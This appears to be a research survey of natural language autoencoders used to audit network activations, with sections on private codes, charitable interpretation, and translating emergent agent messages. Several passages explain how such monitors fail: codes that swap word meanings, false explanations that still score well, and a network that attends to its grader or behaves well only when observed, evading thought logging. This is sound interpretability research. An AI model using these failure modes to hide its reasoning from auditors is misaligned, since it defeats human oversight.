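A private code is a partial relabelling that develops between a verbalizer and its reconstructor without anyone designing it. Some wording carries information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor even though it is false in its ordinary sense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting the texts and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. If the reconstructor depended on odd spellings, a particular order or unusual word choices, rewriting should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each reduced the FVE only slightly, and the losses did not grow as training went on. Removing contradictions or condensing a text to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but these changes delete information, so they should reduce it even without a code.

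These results are good evidence against codes that depend on the form of the text, but much weaker evidence against a swap of meanings. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "copyright" for trademarks, and its reconstructor had learned to treat any mention of copyright as a mention of trademarks. Translating the text into French would change "copyright" to "droit d'auteur", and a reconstructor that could process French could recover the activation as well as before, so the text would pass the test even though it was false.

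To detect a code of this sort, researchers need to know what the activation actually contains. For *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto trained small networks from scratch on 120,000 invented stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. Since the slots are filled at random, the activation cannot contain the activity or the ending.

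Dingeto then trained NLAs on these activations. To find out which words the reconstruction depended on, he changed one claim at a time and measured how far the score fell. The score is based on the cosine, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. He rescaled it so that a mismatched activation would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer correctly named Mia but put her at a market with a mirror, and added that she went on to paint. The text scored 0.94. Changing "Mia" lowered the score by only 0.01, while changing "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14. The reconstructor relied mostly on the false words. The network had not yet reached the activity in the story, so "paint" couldn't have been a report of it and must have conveyed some other information.

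Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three on these stories and two on a differently structured set about a marketplace. In the affected slots, the share of claims the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto also replaced each reconstructor with one that had never seen its partner's texts. The share of claims in these slots that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53 to 89 percent with the original reconstructors to 8 to 23 percent with the replacements. True claims still mattered, so the drop occurred because the replacements lacked a convention that the original pairs had developed together, not simply because they were worse at the task.

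These networks were tiny, and their NLAs always filled in all five slots, including two about which the activation held no information. The words in those two slots were free to carry other information, and a verbalizer that can use all of English may have less need to use words this way. But a similar pattern appeared with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The reconstruction depended on 48 percent of the words its verbalizer produced, and only 6 percent of them were true.

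The evidence for larger models is mixed. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two publicly released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B, and measured how much the texts helped each reconstructor pick out a true account of a conversation from slightly altered ones. With Qwen's texts, Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own. With Gemma's texts, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's reconstructor and the model that writes its texts share some conventions. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, Gemma's reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and he has no explanation for this.

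Dingeto also rewrote the texts of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, in some cases by masking words.

| Change to the text | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Shuffling lowers the score far more here than in Anthropic's test, because Dingeto scrambled individual words while Anthropic moved whole bullet points. Scrambling words destroys much of a text's meaning, so the drop is not evidence of a hidden code. The pattern suggests that the score depends on the text's ordinary meaning.

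The standard recipe alone can therefore produce private codes in small models. For the large NLAs that auditors use, the tests have found little in the form of the text to suggest a code, but they would probably have missed one that swapped the meanings of words.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even an NLA with no private code can score well with a false text. Šekrst and Geld imagine a text which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, so the reconstructor may not need the second, which explains what the state does. If so, deleting the explanation would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might do the same.

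The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To bring the two close together, a text has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to say what the activation does.
3. A claim about what the activation does can be false and still leave the rebuilt activation just as close.
4. Therefore, a high score does not show that such a claim is true.

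Unlike in relabelling, every word in the example has its ordinary meaning, and the part that identifies the state is true. An auditor who checked the text against the conversation would find "sorry" and "unfortunately" there, and might therefore trust the rest of the text.

The argument doesn't show that the score is completely insensitive to the explanatory part of a text, as Šekrst and Geld sometimes say. A false explanation can score as well as a true one, but true explanations might still score better on average, in which case a high score would be weak evidence that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld concede that explanatory words can change the reconstruction. They insist only that the score depends on how the words change it, regardless of whether the words are true.

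An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to show that a claim's truth affects how much it helps the reconstruction. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the descriptions into claims and judge each one against the input. They deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The trends were noisy, and the researchers concluded that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

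Šekrst and Geld reply that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment did not test explanations of what the network was doing. They also think closeness explains the results better than truth does. A false claim that names the right dynasty but the wrong king still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, and true claims tend to be the closest. They add that if the score favoured truth, further training should have lowered the rate of false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat.

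The first reply is correct. The second is plausible, but deleting claims can't establish it, because the true claims in the experiment probably also differed from the false ones in topic and level of detail. A better comparison would be to replace a claim with a false one of the same kind and change nothing else.

Dingeto did this with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of web text, changed each to a false alternative, and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.05. It did for 2.1 percent of the claims, compared with 4.2 percent at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10. The unedited descriptions scored 0.84 on average, so a description can score very well even though hardly any of its specific claims detectably affect the score.

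The edits had to be small for this to work. Dingeto tried two models as editors. One often rewrote the words around a claim as well, which made the reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on specific claims as it was. He used the other, whose edits were valid 99.3 percent of the time.

The figure of 2 percent is a lower bound, because the score is not very sensitive. In a separate check, Dingeto used reconstruction to look for a topic that he knew the activation encoded, and found it only 28 percent of the time. Some of the other 98 percent of claims may therefore describe something in the activation but affect the score too little to register. The figure also measures how many claims the reconstruction depends on, not how many are true. A claim can be true of the input while contributing nothing to the reconstruction.

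Dingeto's probes suggest why the specifics matter so little. After correcting for chance, they recovered specific facts about the input from a single activation about 6 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for its general subject. Much of the detail does not seem to be in the activation in a form that a simple probe can extract. When the verbalizer supplies such detail anyway, the reconstructor can rebuild the activation without using it, so false details of this kind are confabulations rather than a code that carries information to the reconstructor.

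These results fit with Anthropic's. General claims about a text's subject can supply most of the information needed to reconstruct the activation. That would explain why deleting true claims makes the reconstruction much worse, while the names and quotations added to them make little difference. Together, the two experiments support premise 3 for details of the input, but neither tested it for claims about what the network is doing.

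To help test those claims, Šekrst and Geld suggest that an auditor edit the part of the text that describes what the state does, then use the reconstructor to produce an activation from each version. If the result doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor still needs evidence from the network's behaviour. To look for it, the auditor can add the difference vector between the two reconstructions to the network's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

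Training for reconstruction can also remove explanations that an NLA had begun to give. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps of joint training. In one test, Qwen answered mathematics problems without showing its working, and a judge checked whether the NLA's text named a plausible method. Another tested whether the texts revealed when a passage of prose was written. Scores on both tests rose during the first 100 steps and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information is more useful to an auditor than to the reconstructor, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with text that improves reconstruction.

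A text can score well by quoting the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version of the NLA that received activations from twelve consecutive positions, and its texts copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the input, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the input, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. Most of the score could therefore come from copying. A quotation is true of the input and identifies the activation well, but an auditor learns nothing from it that isn't already in the transcript.

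## Charity: assuming that the speaker is mostly right and reasonable

Training an NLA starts with Claude guessing what a sensible network would be thinking about a passage. People who translate unfamiliar languages similarly assume that the speakers are sensible. Charity is the rule of choosing the translation that makes the speaker mostly right or reasonable. Neil Wilson coined the name in 1959. Quine used the rule only to weed out silly translations, but Donald Davidson thought nobody could begin to interpret a language without it.

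### Two unknowns behind each utterance

What a person says depends both on what her words mean and on what she believes. In Davidson's account, an interpreter can observe that a speaker holds a sentence true on a particular occasion, but not what the sentence means or which belief leads her to hold it true. He could work out either the meaning or the belief if he knew the other, but at the start he knows neither. His problem is like having to find two numbers when he knows only that they add up to ten.

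The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Davidson's work. A woman looks at an emerald and says, "That emerald is blue." Her interpreter can explain the remark in two ways:

| | If her word "blue" means green | If her word "blue" means blue |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes | The emerald is green | The emerald is blue |
| Her remark is | True | False |

If a speaker calls an emerald "blue", charity favours translating her word as "green", because that makes her belief true. But the interpreter also has to consider her other remarks. If she also calls grass and limes "blue", taking the word to mean blue would make her wrong about the colour of almost everything green. If she calls grass "green" and only emeralds "blue", making her right about emeralds requires an odd definition, in which "blue" means green for emeralds and blue for everything else. The interpreter has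 to weigh the truth of her beliefs against the simplicity of her language.

A decoder adds a third unknown. Suppose an NLA's text describes a conversation as being about copyright when it is about trademarks. The network may have confused the two, the verbalizer may use "copyright" to mean trademarks, or the verbalizer may have made the claim up. Assuming that the network was right rules out the first explanation, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two.

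### What the translator should maximise

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson's interpreter builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true, such as "'Der Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", and derives them all from a limited stock of words and rules. Under the principle of charity, he prefers the theory on which the sentences speakers hold true are true as often as is plausible, judged by his own view of the facts. In later work, Davidson asked the interpreter to maximise how intelligible speakers are, rather than how much he agrees with them, which sometimes means attributing a false belief to them.

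Davidson defended charity by arguing that a person can be wrong about a particular thing only against a background of true beliefs. Someone who says that "emeralds" are soft, purple and edible, and grow on trees, is probably using the word to mean plums and is right about them, rather than wrong about emeralds.

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that counting agreements gives the wrong result when a speaker has an obvious reason to be mistaken. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini in the garden, out of sight. A translator could make Paul's remark true only by taking it to be about the man in the garden, whom Paul knows nothing about. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the translator instead looks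 for the translation that makes the connections between the speaker's beliefs, the speaker's desires and the world as similar as possible to the translator's own. People form beliefs about what they can see, so Paul has said something false about the man in front of him.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, a reply to Davidson under the same title, made a similar allowance for error and stated it more exactly. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the causes of his movements, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Karl should believe what he ought to believe on his own evidence. For this to hold, there must be a method of reasoning M and a set of basic values V that Karl and the interpreter roughly share:

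M(interpreter's evidence) ≈ interpreter's beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(interpreter's beliefs) ≈ interpreter's desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

If Karl has had misleading evidence, the interpreter should attribute to him the mistakes that he himself would have made on the same evidence.

Lewis's interpreter looks for the best joint fit with six principles, of which charity is only one. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. His speech should follow a convention of truthfulness, so that if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to say it only when there is one and expects the same of others. Fairly simple rules should generate the meanings of his sentences, and his beliefs should be the same whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or in his own. Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is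 disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.

### Whether charity finds the truth

Quine regarded charity as practical advice. A translator who credits speakers with beliefs about rabbits rather than rabbit parts will have easier conversations, but that doesn't make "rabbit" the one correct translation. Davidson conceded much of this. He thought an interpreter could credit the woman with the emerald with either the true belief or the false one, as long as he kept interpreting her consistently, and that nothing in the world would show which choice was right.

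He thought several interpretations could capture the same facts about meaning equally well. He compared choosing between them to choosing between temperature scales. 20°C and 68°F describe the same warmth, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal.

The comparison with temperature scales is less reassuring than it sounds. A fixed formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the warmer of two rooms is the same on either scale. But the two interpretations of the woman differ on whether she has made a mistake, which matters to someone deciding whether to correct her. Auditors are often in a similar position, because they may be trying to find out whether a network has misunderstood its task.

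Lewis was more optimistic. He thought that his principles partly define what beliefs, desires and meanings are, so nothing counts as Karl's system of beliefs unless it more or less conforms to them. If so, the assumption of charity could not turn out to be wrong about Karl. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy in how sentences divide into meaningful parts, and in cases where no interpretation satisfies every principle, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two interpretations could attribute different beliefs to Karl and both fit the principles perfectly. Anyone who proved that they could, he wrote, would have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

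Lewis called this a credo, and it is hard to treat it as anything more, because no example could count against it. He would take any two rival interpretations that both fit perfectly as evidence of a missing principle. He later appealed to natural properties to try to supply that principle.

More importantly for neural networks, Lewis separated the definition of belief from the empirical claim that nearly every human has a system of beliefs, desires and meanings that fits his principles. He considered that claim so well confirmed that people take it for granted, but we can't assume the same about a network. If no assignment of beliefs and desires fits the network well, then by Lewis's definition it has none, and a charitable translation would attribute beliefs to it that it doesn't have.

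In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) also admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not the only one of his kind. It isn't obvious whether a language model's kind would be other networks with the same design or the people whose writing it learned from, and charity might give different results in each case.

### Beliefs and desires in language models

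Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's project to neural networks. He wants researchers to explain networks in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. A list of active concepts can't distinguish a network that represents "Kill humans" from one that represents "Don't kill humans", because "kill" and "humans" could be active in both. Researchers also need to know the network's attitude to the proposition, since a network that represents some group as often being denied loans might be recording a fact or pursuing a goal.

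Chalmers's long-term aim is a system that records a network's attitudes as they change, which he calls thought logging. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, and then adopts making that move as a goal. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about Karl. Researchers actually have nearly all the computational facts about a network, including its weights and activations, but they lack a complete theory of how those facts determine its attitudes. Some existing theories say that a state represents whatever it carries information about, while others say that what it represents depends on how the system uses it. According to Chalmers, theories based on use work better for abstract concepts but often allow several interpretations.

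According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use this theory to address a puzzle about language models that make up a new name for a new thing. If a model only passed on human text, as a photocopier does, it would be hard to see how the name could refer to anything, but a model with intentions could intend the name to refer to that thing.

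Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants. An argument of this kind might go as follows:

1. A system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour.
2. The hypothesis that a chatbot wants to give helpful answers, and believes much of what well-read people believe, explains a great deal of what it writes.
3. No rival hypothesis explains its behaviour as well.
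4. Therefore, the chatbot wants to give helpful answers.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. An interpretationist can reply that having intentions requires nothing more than behaviour that intentions explain well enough. The dispute then depends on premise 1.

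Someone who accepts premise 1 may still doubt premise 3. A chatbot that wants to help and one that wants high marks from a grader will mostly write the same things, since graders mostly reward help. An interpretationist can tell them apart only in situations where the two desires lead to different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act, and judge the evidence inconclusive.

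Chalmers avoids part of this debate by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, such as bringing the room to 70 degrees. But an auditor still has to find out which generalized goals a network has.

### When the network is mistaken, deceptive or unlike people

The main objection to charity is that it works best for ordinary cases, while auditors are usually looking for exceptions. Suppose a network's internal messages are about its grader in one run out of a hundred, and a decoder always describes them as sensible work on the user's task. The decoder would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every run the auditors were looking for.

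Lewis's version can handle mistakes that a person would make on the same evidence, but networks also make mistakes that no person would. Chalmers points out that language models sometimes give different answers to the same question depending on its wording, and he compares the models to people with no definite belief about a subject. A translator looking for one reasonable belief behind these answers could easily attribute to the network a belief it doesn't have.

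Deception is harder to handle. Lewis makes an exception for speakers with a reason to deceive, but an interpreter can't tell when to apply it without knowing something about Karl's desires. Lewis describes a procedure, modelled on Davidson's, in which the interpreter starts by assuming that Karl believes and wants roughly what the interpreter does. The interpreter uses this assumption to set aside the occasions when Karl might be lying, interprets the rest of Karl's speech, and then works out Karl's desires from all his behaviour. If these desires change the interpreter's view of when Karl was lying, the interpreter repeats the process until the results stop changing.

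This could expose a liar whose actions conflict with his words. But if a network behaves well whenever anyone is watching, an interpreter who starts by trusting it will find nothing to revise, and one who starts by suspecting a hidden plan may not either, since the plan would include behaving well under observation. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour before considering what his words mean. This relies less on what Karl says, but it doesn't help if trust and suspicion both explain everything he does.

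A network may also have a psychology unlike a human one. Chalmers accepts this but argues that anything with desires must at least tend to do what it believes will satisfy them, because that is part of what belief and desire are. This requirement rules out very few interpretations. A man who walks into the rain without an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that the sky is clear, or he may know it is raining and want to get wet. People usually choose the first explanation because they assume he has ordinary desires, but a network may not have ordinary desires. Chalmers also warns that a sophisticated AI could find many ways to evade thought logging.

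### Charity built into decoders

Some decoders learn a charitable assumption during training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about NLAs, reports that for the warm start Anthropic told Claude to "imagine the internal processing of a hypothetical language model" reading a passage. This is close to Grandy's principle, in which the translator puts himself in the speaker's place. Claude may be better suited to this than a person, since it is also a language model. But it still describes what a competent reader would notice, so its summaries rarely give the verbalizer examples of a network that has missed the point or is concealing something.

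Denamganaï explains that many of the training questions for activation oracles are about a system prompt, a set of instructions that the target network received but the oracle can't see. If the instruction was to answer as a pirate, the training answer is that instruction. This assumes that the network took in the instruction. A capable network probably did if the instruction was simple, so most of the training answers will be right. But when the network ignored or misread its instructions, the oracle learns to report what the network should have taken in.

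Probes depend on a similar assumption. Chalmers notes that to train a probe for a proposition, researchers must know when that proposition is true. In one experiment he describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and fitted probes to read the state of the board from its activations. The labels came from the real board, so if the network misread a position, the label would not have matched what the network represented. Accurate predictions from the probe are evidence that such errors are uncommon, but they can't show what the network represented when it misread the board.

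The same assumption affects how researchers score translations. When they check an NLA's claims against the input, they count a claim as false if the input contradicts it. If the network had mistaken trademarks for copyright and the verbalizer correctly reported this by writing "copyright", they would count the claim as false.

### An NLA that starts from false texts

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, tested how much an NLA depends on whether its starting texts are sensible. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, changing only the instructions they gave Claude for writing the warm-start texts. They call a claim "plausible", rather than "true", if it is true of the passage the network was reading, because nobody knows what the network was computing, and a claim that is false of the passage might conceivably be right about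 the network.

In the first test, every starting text ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added it to its texts. Joint training ran for about 780 steps and removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100. Texts were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor identify the activation, so the verbalizer scored better by using the space for something else. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 9 percent of texts after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200.

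In the main experiment, Claude was asked to write statements that were related to each passage but entirely false. For an advertisement about a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. But Claude often included something true, and it almost always quoted the passage's last words correctly.

Zhang and Turner then ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split the resulting texts into claims and scored how true each was of the passage, from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to be lenient and to skip claims it couldn't settle.

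| | Normal starting texts | False starting texts |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false texts eventually almost matched the normal NLA in reconstruction, but its claims were still about eleven times less likely to be plausible. Joint training also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible than they were at the start.

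Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for such good reconstruction from nearly worthless descriptions. The first is that the few true details may be enough, especially the quotation of the last words. They trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which deals with the end of the passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use, as the false words did in Dingeto's small networks. For example, Claude might tend to invent Portuguese villages for one sort of subject and Japanese pottery for another. Both explanations could be right, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

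The exact percentages deserve some caution. In the one pair of outputs that Zhang and Turner print, both texts are roughly on topic and quote the unfinished word "exer" at the end of a passage about exercise. It is surprising that a lenient judge found only 0.7 percent of such claims plausible, so the figure may depend heavily on how the judge divided and scored them. The model was also small, and they used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme judged true. But the same judge scored both NLAs in the experiment, so the scoring method is less likely to explain the large gap between them.

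The result means that a plausible NLA text is weak evidence that the verbalizer has read the network correctly. Much of its plausibility comes from the starting texts, and reconstruction would have been nearly as good without it. How weak the evidence is depends on how often the verbalizer would write the same thing if it were wrong:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text if the network is doing the task) / P(text if it is thinking about the grader)

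Suppose the verbalizer outputs "It is working out the answer" in 95 percent of runs where the network is doing that, and in 90 percent of runs where the network is instead computing something about the grader. The text is then only about 1.06 times as likely (95/90) in the first case as in the second. However sensible the text sounds, an auditor who began with odds of 9 to 1 that the network was working out the answer should raise them only to 9.5 to 1.

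An unexpected claim can be stronger evidence if the verbalizer rarely makes it when it is false. The Carthage results give some reason to take such claims seriously, since joint training tends to remove remarks unrelated to the activation. But the NLA that started from false texts kept making false claims about the passage that helped reconstruction. A claim about a grader might therefore depend on something real in the activation and still misdescribe it.

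## Same belief or same behaviour: translating the messages of trained agents

Lewis's interpreter had to infer what Karl believed from everything Karl did. An observer of the signalling games Lewis described in 1969 has much less to infer, because she can see the speaker's situation, the signal and what the listener then does. Researchers who train agents to communicate can also see all three, and Andreas and colleagues used this information to build a translator for the agents' messages.

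### Meaning as convention

In a signalling game, only the sender knows the state of the world, and the receiver has to choose the action that suits that state. After each round, both players find out whether the action was right (Bernard, 2023, *Language Emergence*).

Suppose the sender can raise a red or a blue flag to tell the receiver whether it is raining, and the receiver can take an umbrella or leave it at home. If the sender raises red for rain and blue otherwise, and the receiver takes an umbrella only on seeing red, they always succeed. They would do just as well with the colours exchanged. Red means rain only because these two players have come to use it that way, which is how Denamganaï understands Lewis's point. A translator therefore has to find out which convention this pair follows.

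After a few rounds, the observer knows that the sender raises the red flag when it rains and that the receiver then takes an umbrella. What she has seen fits both "It is raining", which describes the sender's situation, and "Take an umbrella", which describes the receiver's response. The choice between these translations doesn't affect anyone's success when each state calls for its own action, but it starts to matter when several states call for the same one. If the sender has one flag for rain and another for hail, and the receiver takes an umbrella for both, the flags indicate different weather but have the same effect.

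Andreas and colleagues considered two criteria for deciding whether two messages mean the same thing. Under the belief criterion, the messages must lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation, and under the behaviour criterion, to the same actions.

### A language with no word for "hexagon"

Andreas and colleagues use a game about three shapes to show how far the two criteria can diverge. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker sees one shape and sends a word, and the listener has to pull the lever, marked "large" or "small", that matches the shape's size.

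As a numerical example, suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely. "Few" then applies only to the triangle, and "many" applies to the hexagon and the octagon. The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the belief that "hexagon" produces. It is zero for identical beliefs and grows as the translated message gives less probability to what the original message made likely.

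| Word the listener hears | Belief (triangle, hexagon, octagon) | Distance from "hexagon" | Chance of pulling "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| "many" | (0, ½, ½) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ½ |
| "few" | (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 1 |

The belief criterion translates "hexagon" as "many", which leaves the listener unsure but doesn't mislead him. The behaviour criterion translates it as "few", because only "few" guarantees that he pulls the right lever. He does so because he falsely believes that the shape is a triangle.

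The behaviour criterion is based on one decision, so its translation can fail when the listener has to make another. If someone asked him how many sides the shape had, "few" would lead him to say three, whereas "many" would at least narrow the answer to six or eight. Andreas and colleagues accepted that the behaviour criterion would be the natural choice if they only wanted people and agents to work together. They chose the belief criterion because they also wanted users to form true beliefs about how the system works, as an auditor would.

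### How the translator works

Let *x*ₐ be what the speaker observes, *x*_b what the listener observes, and *z* a message. The belief that *z* produces is a probability for every situation the speaker might be in:

β(*z*, *x*_b) = p(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*_b) ∝ p(*z* | *x*ₐ) · p(*x*ₐ | *x*_b)

The first factor on the right is how likely the speaker would be to send *z* in situation *x*ₐ. The second is how likely that situation is, given what the listener already sees. The measure of a translation from *z* to *z′* is the average divergence between the two beliefs,

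q(*z*, *z′*) = E[ KL( β(*z*, *x*_b) ‖ β(*z′*, *x*_b) ) | *z*, *z′* ]

where the average gives most weight to situations in which speakers of both languages would be likely to use these messages. The translation of an agent's message is the English phrase with the smallest q.

A more obvious method would be to choose the phrase people use most often in the situations where agents send the message. Andreas and colleagues illustrate the problem with speakers who face a difficult formula. A speaker of one language says "not sure", while speakers of the other sometimes say "dunno" but often just say "yes". Suppose hard and easy formulas are equally common, and an agent sends one particular vector for every hard formula and no easy one. People say "yes" to every easy formula, bluff with "yes" on 80 percent of the hard ones, and say "dunno" to the rest. This method would translate the vector as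 "yes". But a listener who hears "yes" should give a probability of only 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, to the formula being hard. The divergence is 0.81 for "yes" and zero for "dunno", so the belief criterion picks "dunno", which is the better translation even though people say it less often.

Computing q exactly would require a sum over every possible situation, so Andreas and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

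1. Draw a situation for the speaker and one for the listener from the known probabilities of the game.
2. Keep the listener's situation fixed and draw several others that the speaker might have been in instead.
3. For each of the speaker's possible situations, compute how likely the agent would be to send the vector and how likely a person would be to use the candidate phrase.
4. Turn these numbers into two beliefs and compute the divergence between them.
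5. Repeat, take the weighted average, and choose the phrase with the lowest result.

The first probability in step 3 comes from the agent's network. The researchers add random noise to every message during training, which also lets them work out how likely the agent would have been to send nearly the same vector in another situation. The second probability comes from a small network they fit to transcripts of people playing the game.

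The method avoids the relabelling problem, which prevents reconstruction scores from showing whether the words are right. An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor can both swap "answer" and "grader" without changing the score. Here, human players determine what the English phrases mean. If someone swapped "olive" and "magenta" in the finished dictionary, each phrase would produce the wrong belief about the colour, and q would rise.

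### What a close match guarantees

The belief criterion ignores what the listener does, but a good match in belief still limits how badly he can do. Proposition 1 in *Translating Neuralese* concerns simple games in which one player sends one message and the other takes one action, for a reward between 0 and 1. The listener is rational, in the sense that he takes the action with the highest expected reward given his beliefs. If q(*z*, *z′*) ≤ D, then

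expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The proof uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. By a standard inequality, the KL divergence is at least 2δ², so if the average divergence is at most D, the average δ is at most √(D/2). Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with another changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ. The proof replaces the belief twice, once to move to the translated belief, under which the listener's choice is best, and once to move back. The total loss is therefore at most 2√(D/2), or √(2D).

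The proposition's bound is informative only for very close translations. With D = 0.02, the listener loses at most 0.2, but with D = 0.5 the bound is 1, the whole range of rewards, so it excludes nothing. The hexagon example has D = 0.69, which gives a bound of about 1.18. A listener who hears "many" in that example loses half the reward on average, but the bound would also allow a loss of all of it.

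A translation that preserves the listener's behaviour is not guaranteed to preserve his belief. With "few", the listener does no worse in the lever game, yet his belief about the shape is as wrong as it could be. This asymmetry is a good reason to prefer the belief criterion when a close match in belief is available.

Proposition 2 covers the case where people have several ways of playing. Some drivers might report their position on the map and others their position relative to the intersection. If no two of these strategies share any messages, and every message from the agent has an exact equivalent (q = 0) in one strategy and none in the others, the translator will use only phrases from the matching strategy, however few people follow it. This is because the translator chooses the phrase with the smallest q, which also gave "dunno" its advantage over "yes". The result requires at least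 one person to play as the agent does.

### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the first two, both players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. The candidate translations were single words for colours and the 50 most common two-word phrases from descriptions of birds.

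The third was the driving game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 382 games on five road layouts, each an eight-by-eight grid. The researchers told them they were driving in thick fog near another car they couldn't see. They could send messages of one to three words. The researchers kept 100 games for testing.

In the test of whether a translation produced the right belief, a listener saw the translated message and two possible situations, and guessed which one the speaker had been in. Random guessing scores 0.50. Denamganaï later used the same kind of game for his lineup tests of NLAs. In the table, "direct" is the method that counts what people say in the same situation.

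| | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to simulated person, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Agent to simulated person** | | | |
| Random translation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct method | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Belief criterion | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| **Person to agent** | | | |
| Random translation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
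| Direct method | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Belief criterion | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The belief criterion did best every time. For colours, it let the simulated person do slightly better with an agent's translated messages than with a real person's words. Andreas and colleagues take this to mean that the agents had found a better strategy than people use and the translation preserved it. The translator may instead have been well suited to this listener, since the researchers built both from the same sort of human data.

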